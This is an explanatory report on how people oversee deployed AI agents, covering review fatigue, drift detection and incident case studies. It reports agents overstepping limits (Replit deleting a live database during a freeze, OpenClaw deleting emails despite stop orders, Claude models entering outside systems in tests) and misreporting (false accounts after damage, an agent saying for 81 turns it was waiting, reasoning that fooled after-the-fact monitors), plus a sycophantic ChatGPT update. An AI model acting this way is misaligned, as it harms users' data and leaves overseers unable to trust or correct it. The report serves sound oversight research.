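Part of that gap comes from who uses AI, and the gap between AI-written and other pull requests disappears when each contributor is given equal weight. The fleet operators' review rate was already lower in early 2024, at about 50%, before agents were in use, but it has fallen a long way since.

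In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that the number and size of AI-assisted pull requests led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI to help with reviewing didn't report less difficulty keeping up.

### Human checks on other deployed agents

Coding agents dominate the usage records, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who build agents for many kinds of work, including banking, insurance and customer service. The researchers collected data on 86 systems in live or pilot use between April and November 2025, and interviewed 20 development teams.

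The earlier figure of 74% for systems that rely mainly on human evaluation is based on only 31 respondents, so the true share among similar systems could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. Respondents could also choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by a model. The answers therefore show that people take part in checking most of these agents, but not that they do most of the checking.

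"Evaluation" also covers more than supervising an agent at work. It includes experts judging sample answers during development and staff approving an agent's recommendation before acting on it. Some teams had a model score each output, then sent experts the outputs it scored with low confidence and a random sample of those it scored with high confidence. The random sample can reveal faults the model missed.

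Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that many teams limited agents to short, fixed workflows because they didn't trust the agents to work reliably for longer. Even ten steps is a lot to check if the person sees only the result. Some faults also take a long time to surface. Teams building insurance agents said they might learn of a mistake only through a later financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment.

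### What developers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover habits that usage records don't capture, such as whether people read a prompt before approving it. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. Some chose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

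People also said they adjusted their care to the risk, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention if people can tell from the request how risky it is, but the name of a script may not show that.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked whether people who are careful with an agent's code are also careful with its actions. Some actions leave no trace in the code, so reviewing it won't reveal them. For example, an agent might read a file of passwords or delete a database while writing a good program.

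Of the 203 developers in the survey, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Yet 64 of those 105 (61%) often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The type most commonly approved this way was connecting to the internet or outside tools (36%), and the least common was reading passwords or other sensitive files (21%).

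Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, reported taking more care with four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. It may also be that cautious people tend to do both.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether developers heard about the incidents before or after they began approving actions this way, so it doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that telling staff about past accidents will be enough to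 make them read prompts.

These figures describe volunteers' opinions of their own behaviour. "Close review" and "often" mean different things to different people, and approving an action quickly may be reasonable inside an isolated test environment. Wu and colleagues also had to discard most of the 583 submissions they received, many because the respondent finished implausibly fast. The survey is good evidence that a developer can review code carefully yet approve actions carelessly, but weaker evidence of how common this is among developers in general.

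### Shortcuts that supervisors rely on

Interviews better show how people decide that an agent's work is good enough. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent while it worked, but 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched an agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviewees mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, which may explain some of the difference. Survey respondents may also have counted occasional glances at the screen as watching.

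When the interviewees did notice trouble during a run, they often relied on indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Similarly, 17% of Claude Code interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. This makes a rising interruption rate weaker evidence of good oversight, because a person can notice that a task is taking too long without understanding what the agent is doing. Watching for delays also won't catch mistakes that an agent makes quickly.

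Interrupting an agent didn't always help, either. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent kept going wrong after a correction, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. A supervisor in that position may let a doubtful run continue and hope to fix the result later.

After a run, developers commonly treated the agent's plan as a description of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Both shortcuts save a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can miss silent defects, as the experiments on finished code showed. Some developers used these shortcuts only where mistakes mattered little. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues depended on an exact understanding of how it worked.

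A reviewer can read every line of code and still lack the knowledge to judge it. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the developer said. The feature worked and may have had no faults. However, a company would record this as a complete human review, just as it would a review by someone with ten years' experience of Go.

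Twelve of the interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. People with less experience, or with less time and money for tools, might check less. The interviews are also more than a year old, and agents now take on longer tasks, so people can rely less on quick glances and small, easily checked pieces of work.

Even experts need shortcuts to check an agent's work. In the biology laboratory where Passi and Singh saw an agent use one fruit fly as a proxy for a whole group, the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, described another error that is hard to see. The agent had to label each frame of a video of a walking fly by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. Ryo used a plot of the left and right legs as a quick check. The two lines should alternate as the fly walks, and if they don't, something has gone wrong.

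But the analysis can involve two programming languages, Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate, and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo's check helps find larger errors, but someone who relied on it alone would approve the faulty labels.

Ryo knew to look for this error because the laboratory's job was to test agents on analyses its scientists already understood. Most supervisors have less time to investigate and no correct answer to compare with. Many may also lack a usable record of what the agent did. Only 41 of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so few of the others could count the faulty actions they had approved.

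## How gradual changes in automated work go unnoticed

An agent that works well when a company first tests it may make twice as many mistakes six months later. To correct this drift, the company needs to know whether the agent, its inputs or its reviewers' standards have changed.

### Where drift comes from

An agent can change without its user doing anything. Its provider may update the underlying model or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. An agent with a long-term memory also changes as it accumulates notes. For example, if an invoice agent records that a supplier bills in euros, it may misread that supplier's first invoice in dollars. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that drift caused by memory can build up over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable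 anomaly at any single step.

The agent can also stay the same while its inputs change. tianpan.co's *The Customer-Facing AI Postmortem When Nothing Crashed* (2026) gives the example of a competitor that drops a feature, and its customers arrive with requests unlike those in the agent's tests. The same might happen in an accounts department after its company buys a foreign business whose suppliers use a different invoice format. The accuracy the department measured in January would still be right for January's invoices, but it would be weak evidence of how accurately the agent handles the new ones.

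When users complained about OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in autumn 2025, the company found signs that the agent's inputs were changing. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a growing share of sessions used "compaction", in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Tests confirmed that Codex did worse the more often a session was compacted. Users were also connecting more tools. The average quality of Codex's work could therefore have fallen even if OpenAI had not changed the model.

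Reviewers' standards can change too. A clerk who rejects every payment without a purchase order in January may let small ones through by March and larger ones by June. Such leniency can hide a change in the agent's work. Suppose faulty payments rise from 2% to 4% of all payments while the clerk's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. The clerk finds faults in 1.6% of payments both before and after, so the department's records show no change.

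### How people come to accept a known fault

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of slide in standards the "normalisation of deviance" after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle was lost when rubber seals called O-rings, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets, failed on a cold morning. Engineers had known for years that the gas was eroding the seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to launch and consistently followed it, though she had expected to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules.

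Vaughan's *System Effects* attributes NASA's acceptance of the damage to how the warnings looked at the time. A flight with damaged seals was often followed by one with little or no damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage seemed to come from circumstances too odd to recur. Engineers came to see recurring damage as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. Every safe return strengthened the belief that the erosion was harmless. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

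NASA also held a four-level formal review before each launch, at which anyone could challenge the engineers' assessment. The review didn't stop the gradual acceptance of the erosion, because the reviewers depended on information and analysis from the project teams that had already accepted it. Everyone at the agency knew about the problem, but the way information moved up the hierarchy hid how serious it was, which Vaughan calls "structural secrecy".

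The same thing could happen to a clerk who works with an invoice agent. The agent pays one bill without a purchase order, then behaves normally for a month. When it happens again, the clerk decides the supplier is a special case. By summer it happens weekly, and the clerk tells a new colleague that this is how the agent handles small bills. A manager who reads only the clerk's monthly summary has no reason to object. The clerk may be right that small bills are safe to pay without a purchase order, but nobody has checked.

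The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) describes the concern that organisations which get away with relaxing their safety rules will build the habit into their culture. The analogy may make AI users seem more careful than they are, because NASA's engineers examined the O-rings after each flight, whereas many people who approve an agent's work never look at its effects.

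Keeping records isn't enough by itself. After Challenger, NASA began recording every anomaly and analysing trends. Seventeen years later it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, because insulating foam broke off during launch, a fault it had also come to accept. Vaughan points to budget pressure and to safety offices funded by the programmes they oversaw. A chart of rising errors helps only if someone has the authority to act on it and doesn't depend on the people whose work it measures.

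### What AI companies found when their products got worse

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of what caused several declines in the quality of their products. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) and *Where the goblins came from* (2026), and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026).

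| What changed | Start | What internal checks showed | Time until the company began to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses | 24 April 2025 | Tests and a trial with users looked good, but some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off | 3 days |
| Some requests to Claude went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Tests did not capture the decline | 30 days |
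| Claude Code began to reason less by default | 4 March 2026 | Slightly worse results, much faster | 34 days |
| Claude Code kept losing its earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March 2026 | The faulty code passed every review and test | 15 days |
| A new instruction told Claude Code to be brief | 16 April 2026 | No decline in several weeks of testing | 4 days |
| ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often | By November 2025 | A 175% rise that did not seem alarming | About 4 months |

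Users played a large part in uncovering these problems. They began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't open an investigation until late August. In early March 2026, the company started investigating further complaints, but neither its tests nor its employees' own use of Claude Code initially reproduced the problems. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" was discovered after users found the chatbot oddly overfamiliar and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal habits.

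Expert testers were uneasy about the over-agreeable update before launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial, in which a small number of users seemed to like the new model. The update had introduced a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable answers. The trial also measured success partly by such ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that pleased people too much.

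Complaints are an unreliable sign that a model has got worse. Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. Users can also notice a real decline and get its cause wrong. When one user published a detailed analysis of Claude Code's behaviour in 2026, a member of the product's team, posting as bcherny, replied that one of the suspected changes had hidden the model's reasoning on screen but had not reduced it. But dismissing complaints has a downside too. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response before the company confirmed the faults.

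Even a determined search can miss a fault. OpenAI's Codex team assigned some of its best engineers to investigate complaints full-time and asked all employees to use the same setup as customers. The team found several small problems but no single large one. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, describes another fault that had been present since 1 October 2025, a month before the team published its findings. The fault changed the settings of programs that Codex launched, so they behaved differently from the same programs in the user's own terminal. Fitch says that it produced no obvious error message and appeared only in the released version, on certain computers. Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026, 99 days after it shipped.

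An accounts department with one agent and two clerks might take much longer to notice a similar decline, because it doesn't have the large number of users who alerted OpenAI and Anthropic. The post-mortems also cover only declines that someone eventually noticed, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

### Why the checks missed them

A check for wrong answers may miss a gradual change because each answer is acceptable on its own. One mention of a goblin in a reply is harmless, and one slightly flattering reply is hard to call an error. Checks can also miss faults in a task that ends well. Anthropic says its tests missed the 2025 decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A user waiting for the agent to correct itself would still have noticed a problem.

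To see a trend, an organisation needs a baseline, which is a measurement from before the change. OpenAI could calculate the 175% rise in the use of "goblin" because it could count the word in older replies. It had no baseline for flattery because none of its pre-launch tests measured flattery. A baseline must also come from the product that customers use. In 2026, many Anthropic employees were using a different version of Claude Code from the public. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the memory fault in most command-line sessions.

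An average can hide poor results for a small group of users. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model, Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August then raised the share of misrouted requests, to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Some were affected much more than others, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. These users could accurately report that Claude had become unreliable while most people saw nothing unusual.

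ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of its replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in all other replies. OpenAI found that a reward used to train this personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and that the habit then spread to replies that didn't use the personality. If OpenAI had tracked each personality separately from the start, it might have found the cause before it began training GPT-5.5. The new model had the same habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to restrain it.

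An agent's overall error rate can barely change even when its errors rise sharply on one type of work. Suppose its error rate jumps from 2% to 20% on foreign invoices, which make up 2.5% of the total, and stays at 2% on the rest. The overall rate rises only to 2.45%.

Checks also go out of date as products and their uses change. OpenAI says it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so flattery mattered more than it had allowed for in its tests. At Anthropic, the instruction to be brief passed the team's usual tests. When engineers later ran a broader set, one test showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction immediately. Old workarounds can also mislead engineers. In August 2025 Anthropic removed a workaround from December 2024 because engineers thought they had solved the underlying problem, which exposed a deeper bug that the workaround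 had been hiding.

More review might have caught some of these faults. After the memory fault in Claude Code, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew where the fault was and doesn't report how often the reviewer would raise false alarms on sound code.

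The reduction in Claude Code's reasoning is a different case because the checks worked. Tests showed slightly worse results, which Anthropic considered acceptable in exchange for faster answers. It explained the change to users in the product, and reversed it after they said they would rather have the better answers. Monitoring can make such a trade-off visible, but it can't settle a disagreement about standards.

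### How errors persist in long-running agents

The post-mortems cover products over weeks, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines single tasks, using the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The fault that led to failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, then took a median of 67% of the run's length to produce a visible symptom.

In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared in the record before the failure. Agents acted on it in only seven of these. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Agents or their tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the underlying false belief.

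The paper describes an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for an answer. A supervisor reading any single report would have found it reasonable.

The researchers also asked which safeguards could have both detected the fault and reached the part of the system it had affected. An independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents ignored would have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task and its limits in 67%, and human review in 33%. Human review was never the most direct remedy. These figures are judgements, since nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. Claude produced all the annotations, and no person independently checked a sample. In runs where people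 had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude placed the fault's origin within one step of it 59% of the time.

These runs were short benchmark tasks, often with fewer than 40 steps, so they measure how an error persists within a task rather than how an agent changes over months. An error in one task could contribute to that longer-term change if the agent saves it to memory and uses it in the next task.

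There is less evidence on longer periods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, and treats that number as an order of magnitude at best. An agent that handled 50 invoices a day would reach it in a month. *Agent Drift* (2026) distinguishes agents that depart from the original intent, teams of agents that stop agreeing with one another, and agents that develop new strategies. It proposes remedies such as consolidating an agent's memories, but supports them with theory and projected benefits, not results from deployed agents.

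### How long a weekly sample takes to reveal a doubling

A company can look for drift by regularly checking a random sample of outputs. Suppose that an agent's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% and stays there. Each week, reviewers check 50 outputs, and four or more errors raise an alarm. They would expect one error a week before the change and two after it. If reviewers notice every error, the chance of an alarm in any one week after the change is

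1 − [P(0 errors) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)] = 1 − (0.130 + 0.271 + 0.276 + 0.184) ≈ 0.14.

The mean wait is 1 ÷ 0.14, or about seven weeks. If the agent handles 1,000 payments a week, it makes around 140 extra errors in that time.

The experiments on finished work suggest that reviewers often miss at least half of the faults. If they catch only 40% of errors, the agent's error rate appears to be 1.6% after the change, and the same alarm takes more than two years on average to sound. By then the agent has made about 2,400 extra errors.

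| Errors that reviewers see | Errors needed for an alarm | Mean wait after the doubling | Mean time between false alarms before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 7 weeks | 1 year |
| All | 3 | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 40% | 4 | 2 years and 3 months | 27 years |
| 40% | 3 | 5 months | 2 years and 6 months |

When reviewers miss most errors, lowering the threshold to three helps a great deal, and false alarms remain rare. If reviewers caught every error, the same threshold would cause a false alarm every three months. A company therefore needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch before it can choose a sensible threshold. If the alarm hasn't sounded for two years, the agent might be stable, or the threshold might be too high for the company's reviewers.

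Checking more outputs also helps. If reviewers who made no mistakes checked 200 outputs a week, with an alarm at nine errors, they would notice the doubled error rate in about two and a half weeks and have only one false alarm a year. But this takes four times as much work, and some of the benefit disappears if reviewers get tired and catch fewer errors.

The example assumes that errors double suddenly. If they rise slowly over six months instead, the alarm is less likely to sound in the early weeks. A random sample is also poor at finding problems in a small group. If foreign invoices are 2.5% of the total, a sample of 50 contains about one, so the company would need to sample them separately.

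### Control charts and fixed reference tasks

Factories have long used control charts to decide when a change in quality is more than chance. The chart shows each week's errors against the normal level, with a limit that is usually three standard deviations above it. For 50 outputs and a normal error rate of 2%, the limit is

50 × 0.02 + 3 × √(50 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.97 errors.

Four errors in a week cross the control limit, so the weekly alarm in the example is an ordinary control chart. It treats each week separately, so a run of weeks with two or three errors each does not set it off. A cumulative sum chart adds up errors across weeks. The company could subtract 1.5 from each week's number of errors, add the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and raise an alarm when the total reaches 3. With perfect reviewers, this would cut the mean wait for an alarm from about seven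 weeks to just under six, with roughly the same number of false alarms.

The calculation takes almost no effort. The work is in checking the chart each week, investigating false alarms, and initially establishing what is normal. A company must also find out why the normal level has moved before updating it from recent data. If it simply recalculates every month, a slow rise in errors also raises the limit, and the higher error rate comes to count as normal.

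Fixed reference tasks can reveal changes in an agent's work without depending on what share of errors reviewers catch. The company keeps a set of tasks with known answers and has the agent repeat them at regular intervals and after every update. The biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed does this with ordinary research tasks to compare agents across versions and prompts. After its 2025 faults, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. It responded to the 2026 faults by promising to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

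Detecting a small decline in an agent's work takes many test tasks. If an agent normally succeeds on 80% of tasks, a company would need to test it on about 2,900 tasks before a change and about 2,900 different ones afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of three percentage points. Using the same tasks both times reduces that number, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out, but experts still have to write the tasks and verify the answers. The agent must also attempt the tasks in the same setup that it uses for real work, or the company could repeat Anthropic's mistake of testing a version without the fault.

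A fixed set of test tasks can't show that the real work has changed. A company can add new tasks, as long as it keeps a core set unchanged to compare with earlier months. It can also save past outputs with agreed verdicts and occasionally have reviewers judge them again. If the agent's score on the core tasks falls, the agent has changed. If that score holds steady while reviewers find more errors in real work, the inputs have probably changed. If reviewers now approve old outputs that they once rejected, their standards have dropped, even if every other figure is unchanged.

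## What incident reports show about who noticed, and when

When an agent deletes someone's files or breaks into the wrong computer, the people affected sometimes describe it publicly. Their accounts can include details that usage records lack, such as whether anyone was watching, how they found out, and whether they could still do anything about it.

### 290 reports of agents mishandling files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub posts, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

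Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness without showing that it caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290, reviewed its work and refined their definitions. The counts therefore depend partly on a model's reading of each report.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. At least six cases involved both problems, since the two numbers add up to 111.

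In about three-quarters of the 105 cases, the main problem was that the action never reached a reviewer, so a more careful reviewer would have made no difference. But missing review and careless review are connected, because users who chose automatic approval were often avoiding hundreds of prompts per session.

The other 185 reports aren't evidence that review worked. Some products let an agent change any file in a project without asking, so the user had nothing to review.

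For the 207 reports of harm or a demonstrated attack, Zhong and colleagues also recorded when the affected user noticed. Where this was known, 83% noticed immediately, 10% later and 8% never. Security researchers reported the cases that users never noticed, which typically involved an agent silently leaking passwords or keys.

The reports behind the 83% are not a fair sample of accidents, because someone who never notices a missing file doesn't report it. Reports of harm that users noticed at once outnumber reports of harm they never noticed by about ten to one. Nobody knows how much more likely harm noticed at once is to end up in a public report. If it is ten times as likely, the two kinds of harm are equally common. If it is a hundred times as likely, unnoticed harm is ten times as common.

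The agents gave users little warning. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 11% it gave a false account, and in the other 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologised. Noticing quickly often didn't help, because 40% of the reports that covered recovery described a permanent loss.

### Five cases compared

Individual incidents show in more detail what a supervisor could see and do. The table compares three recent cases involving AI agents with two older ones involving other kinds of automation.

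| Case | Who was overseeing | What they could see | What revealed the problem | When | Could anyone still stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email deletion, 2026 | The user | The agent at work, from a phone | The user saw emails disappearing | During the deletion | Yes, but only at the computer |
| Replit database, 2025 | The user | The agent's own account | The agent admitted it when questioned | After the deletion | No, but the user recovered the data |
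| Claude models under test, 2026 | Nobody in real time | Complete logs, afterwards | Another company's disclosure | Up to seven months later | No |
| Uber test car, 2018 | An operator in the driver's seat | The road ahead | The operator looked up | About 1 second before impact | No |
| Cigna claims, 2022 | Company doctors | Lists of claims to deny, according to former staff | Journalists obtained internal records | More than ten years after the system began | Only by appeal, claim by claim |

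### Seeing the fault without being able to stop it

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent summarises its session, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

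The agent began deleting emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of Yue ordering it to stop by instant message, without success. She ran to the computer and shut down the agent's processes, but by then it had deleted hundreds of emails.

Yue was watching, understood what was happening and wanted it to stop. Of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, she lacked only causal power. Her order to stop was another message for the agent to interpret, with no more force than the instruction it had already lost. Yan similarly concludes from the case that an instruction in ordinary language isn't necessarily an enforced limit.

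Yue's explanation may be incomplete. She had also tried to remove every instruction to be proactive, and wasn't sure she had found them all. But other users have had the same problem. Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory, and 38 in which the agent ignored an instruction.

Yue said the weeks of success on a test inbox had also made her overconfident. That success was weak evidence of how the agent would handle an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. An accounts department could make the same mistake if it tried an agent on 50 invoices and then gave it 50,000.

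### Relying on the agent to report its own fault

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of a community for software companies, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

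Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin questioned it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that he learned of the deletion only after it was complete. The published accounts don't give the time between the deletion and his discovery, but a shorter delay would not have let him prevent it.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. He recovered the data manually, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it. The agent had been right about the deletion, and Lemkin could find out which of its claims were true only by checking the system itself.

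Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Separating the databases limits the damage an agent can do even if its user isn't paying attention.

### Months of logs that nobody had searched

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and entered another company's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them.

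Anthropic found all three incidents by the second day of its search. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in its logs for about three months before anyone looked for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic acknowledged that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. People had plenty of time to intervene. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, with no human messages between the model's actions.

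The first search also missed an incident because it relied on an AI agent that overlooked a set of records. Anthropic found these records in August while preparing files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The records included a fourth intrusion from about seven months earlier, in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. This is encouraging, but a search with only a 50% chance of finding each such incident would still find all four one time in sixteen. Known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones.

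The company also tested newer monitoring software on three of the incidents. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught this behaviour. But monitors that reviewed the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the most serious incident because they relied on that reasoning, which described the target as only a simulation. Lemkin had similarly relied on the agent's own account.

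*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) examines 22 incidents and finds a recurring gap between an event and its disclosure. In one Australian case, the event took place on 18 June. The developer detected it 54 days later, on 11 August, and it was disclosed after another 44 days, on 24 September.

### When nobody checks the supervisor

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board calculated in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before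 it.

The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design relied on the operator to act in an emergency. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB describes her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation.

Uber had a second level of oversight that also failed. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched this operator's videos before the crash. Managers usually checked a video only after someone reported a possible violation, so a violation nobody saw was unlikely to prompt a check. Uber had rewarded this operator for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

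Managers had reason to suspect a wider problem. In the 11 months to February 2018, video checks had identified 18 operators who broke the phone policy. Yet about five months before the crash, the company had stopped putting a second employee in each car. After the crash, it brought back the second employee and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

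A company can also have figures on its reviewers and not act on them. ProPublica (2023) obtained internal records from Cigna, a large US health insurer that tracked how many claims each of its doctors handled every month. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's software flagged claims when the combination of treatment and diagnosis codes wasn't on an approved list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one former employee said that signing 50 took only 10 seconds.

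One patient, a physician, appealed against Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision, but an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it could not rely on appeals to reveal most mistakes.

Cigna disputed the story, telling ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a longer reply that July, Cigna (2023) said the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it examines. It also said that the software only matches codes and involves no AI, that its doctors review the mismatches, and that a patient's physician can resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

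These points suggest the harm was smaller than readers might assume. They may also explain the speed, since comparing two codes takes little time. But the 94% figure doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the rest. Quick refusals can still be correct, and ProPublica didn't measure how many were wrong. If the former employees' description is accurate, this is a clear example of nominal oversight, because the doctors' signatures added almost no independent judgement.

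### Which failures become public

Incident reports leave out failures that nobody noticed, and they rarely include the times when oversight worked. Someone who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to write about it, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that no system for recording near misses in AI is widely used. Without these successes, the number of incidents is a poor measure of how good the reviewers are. Suppose reviewers at one company stop 990 of 1,000 dangerous actions, while those at another stop 1 of 11. Both companies have ten incidents, but the first company's reviewers caught 99% of the dangerous actions and the second's caught 9%.

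Dramatic stories also spread further than ordinary ones. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue's post about her inbox had close to 10 million views by early March and that speakers discussed it on the main stage of an industry conference. The post would probably have received less attention if Yue hadn't worked on AI safety. A clerk whose agent pays a supplier twice is unlikely to reach as many people, even if such errors are far more common.

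Incident collections share this bias to different degrees. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) covers 36 publicly documented AI failures and rates 81% of them as high or critical in severity. It acknowledges that minor failures are less likely to appear in court documents or regulatory filings. Of the 36 failures, 53% were silent, and the median time to detection was 72 hours.

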